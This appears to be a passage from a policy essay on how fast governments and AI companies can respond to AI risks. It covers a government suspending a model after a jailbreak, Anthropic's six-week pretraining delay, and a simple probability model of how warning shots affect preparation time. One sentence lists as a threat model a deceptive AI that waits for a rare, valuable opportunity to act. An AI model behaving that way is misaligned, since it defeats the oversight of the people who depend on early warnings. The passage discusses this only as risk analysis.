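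The case shows that a government can take a model off the market within a day if it already has a suitable legal power, the developer runs the model on computers it controls, and the developer obeys. This would not have worked against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

It is much weaker evidence about the whole of M, because the government has not published when it learned of the jailbreak or how it assessed the jailbreak. Outsiders can't tell whether the alarm was justified. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claims, a false alarm cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users for more than two weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but the government offered no public evidence that it was serious.

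Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Lifland also supports the power, but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risks is immature. A full review before every order would add to M. A short suspension with the review afterwards would keep most of the speed, and a fixed end date would limit the harm from a mistake.

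### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

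Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining shows that a leading company will sometimes give up time against its competitors even when no incident has prompted it. Because there was no incident, the pause doesn't measure how fast Anthropic can respond to an alarm. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

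The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can use much of what it learns when training starts.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up AI research, but they suggest that a repeated short wait would slow progress more than a single longer delay.

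The training delay is more useful against theft, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. Anthropic gets the full six weeks to improve its security, though that may not be enough.

When a company chooses its own delays, other companies and governments can't plan around them. Fortune (2026) reports that in September, after Anthropic had made some temporary changes of pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

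### Whether warning shots can be relied on

Some people hope for a warning shot, a limited disaster that prompts action before a much larger disaster occurs. The Hugging Face incident had some of this effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, and he later said that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to prepare.

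But OpenAI carried on after earlier warnings in May and June, before anyone outside the company had been harmed. People can become less worried after a narrow escape. NASA's managers had seen foam strike the space shuttle on many flights without disaster and came to treat it as a maintenance problem, until a strike destroyed *Columbia* in 2003.

Warning shots have worked best when the people who felt the harm could also change the rules. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38. The government then allowed new tests to be approved quickly in an emergency, which helped the country test for COVID-19 on a large scale within weeks in 2020. Most other countries had not experienced the outbreak directly and made no such preparations.

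Even people convinced that they should respond to an AI threat may lack the means. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that the world has no technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing progress across all developers. Laws also take time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 but takes effect more than a year later.

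The formula for the chance of prevention can give a rough idea of how these delays matter. Let warning shots arrive at a constant rate w and catastrophes at a constant rate c, independently of each other, and let preparation take a fixed time m after the first warning. The chance that preparation is complete before a catastrophe is

w/(w + c) × e^(−cm)

Suppose that, on average, a warning shot occurs every two years and a catastrophe every ten, and that preparation takes two years after a warning. The chance of finishing preparation in time to prevent the first catastrophe is then 68%. If people ignore half the warnings, it falls to 58%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that completed preparation prevents the catastrophe.

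Threat models differ greatly in how often they produce useful warnings. Cyberattacks provide many, since most victims survive and can describe what happened. A contagious pathogen might provide none, because the first successful release could be the catastrophe. A deceptive model that acts only when a rare, valuable opportunity arises may give no earlier sign, and a gradual loss of human influence may never cause a shock.

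More frequent warnings would help only up to a point. In the example, even weekly warnings would leave the chance of being ready at about 82%, because a catastrophe could still arrive during the two years of preparation. Cutting preparation to six months would raise that limit to 95%. Most of the work needed to shorten preparation has to happen before the warning.
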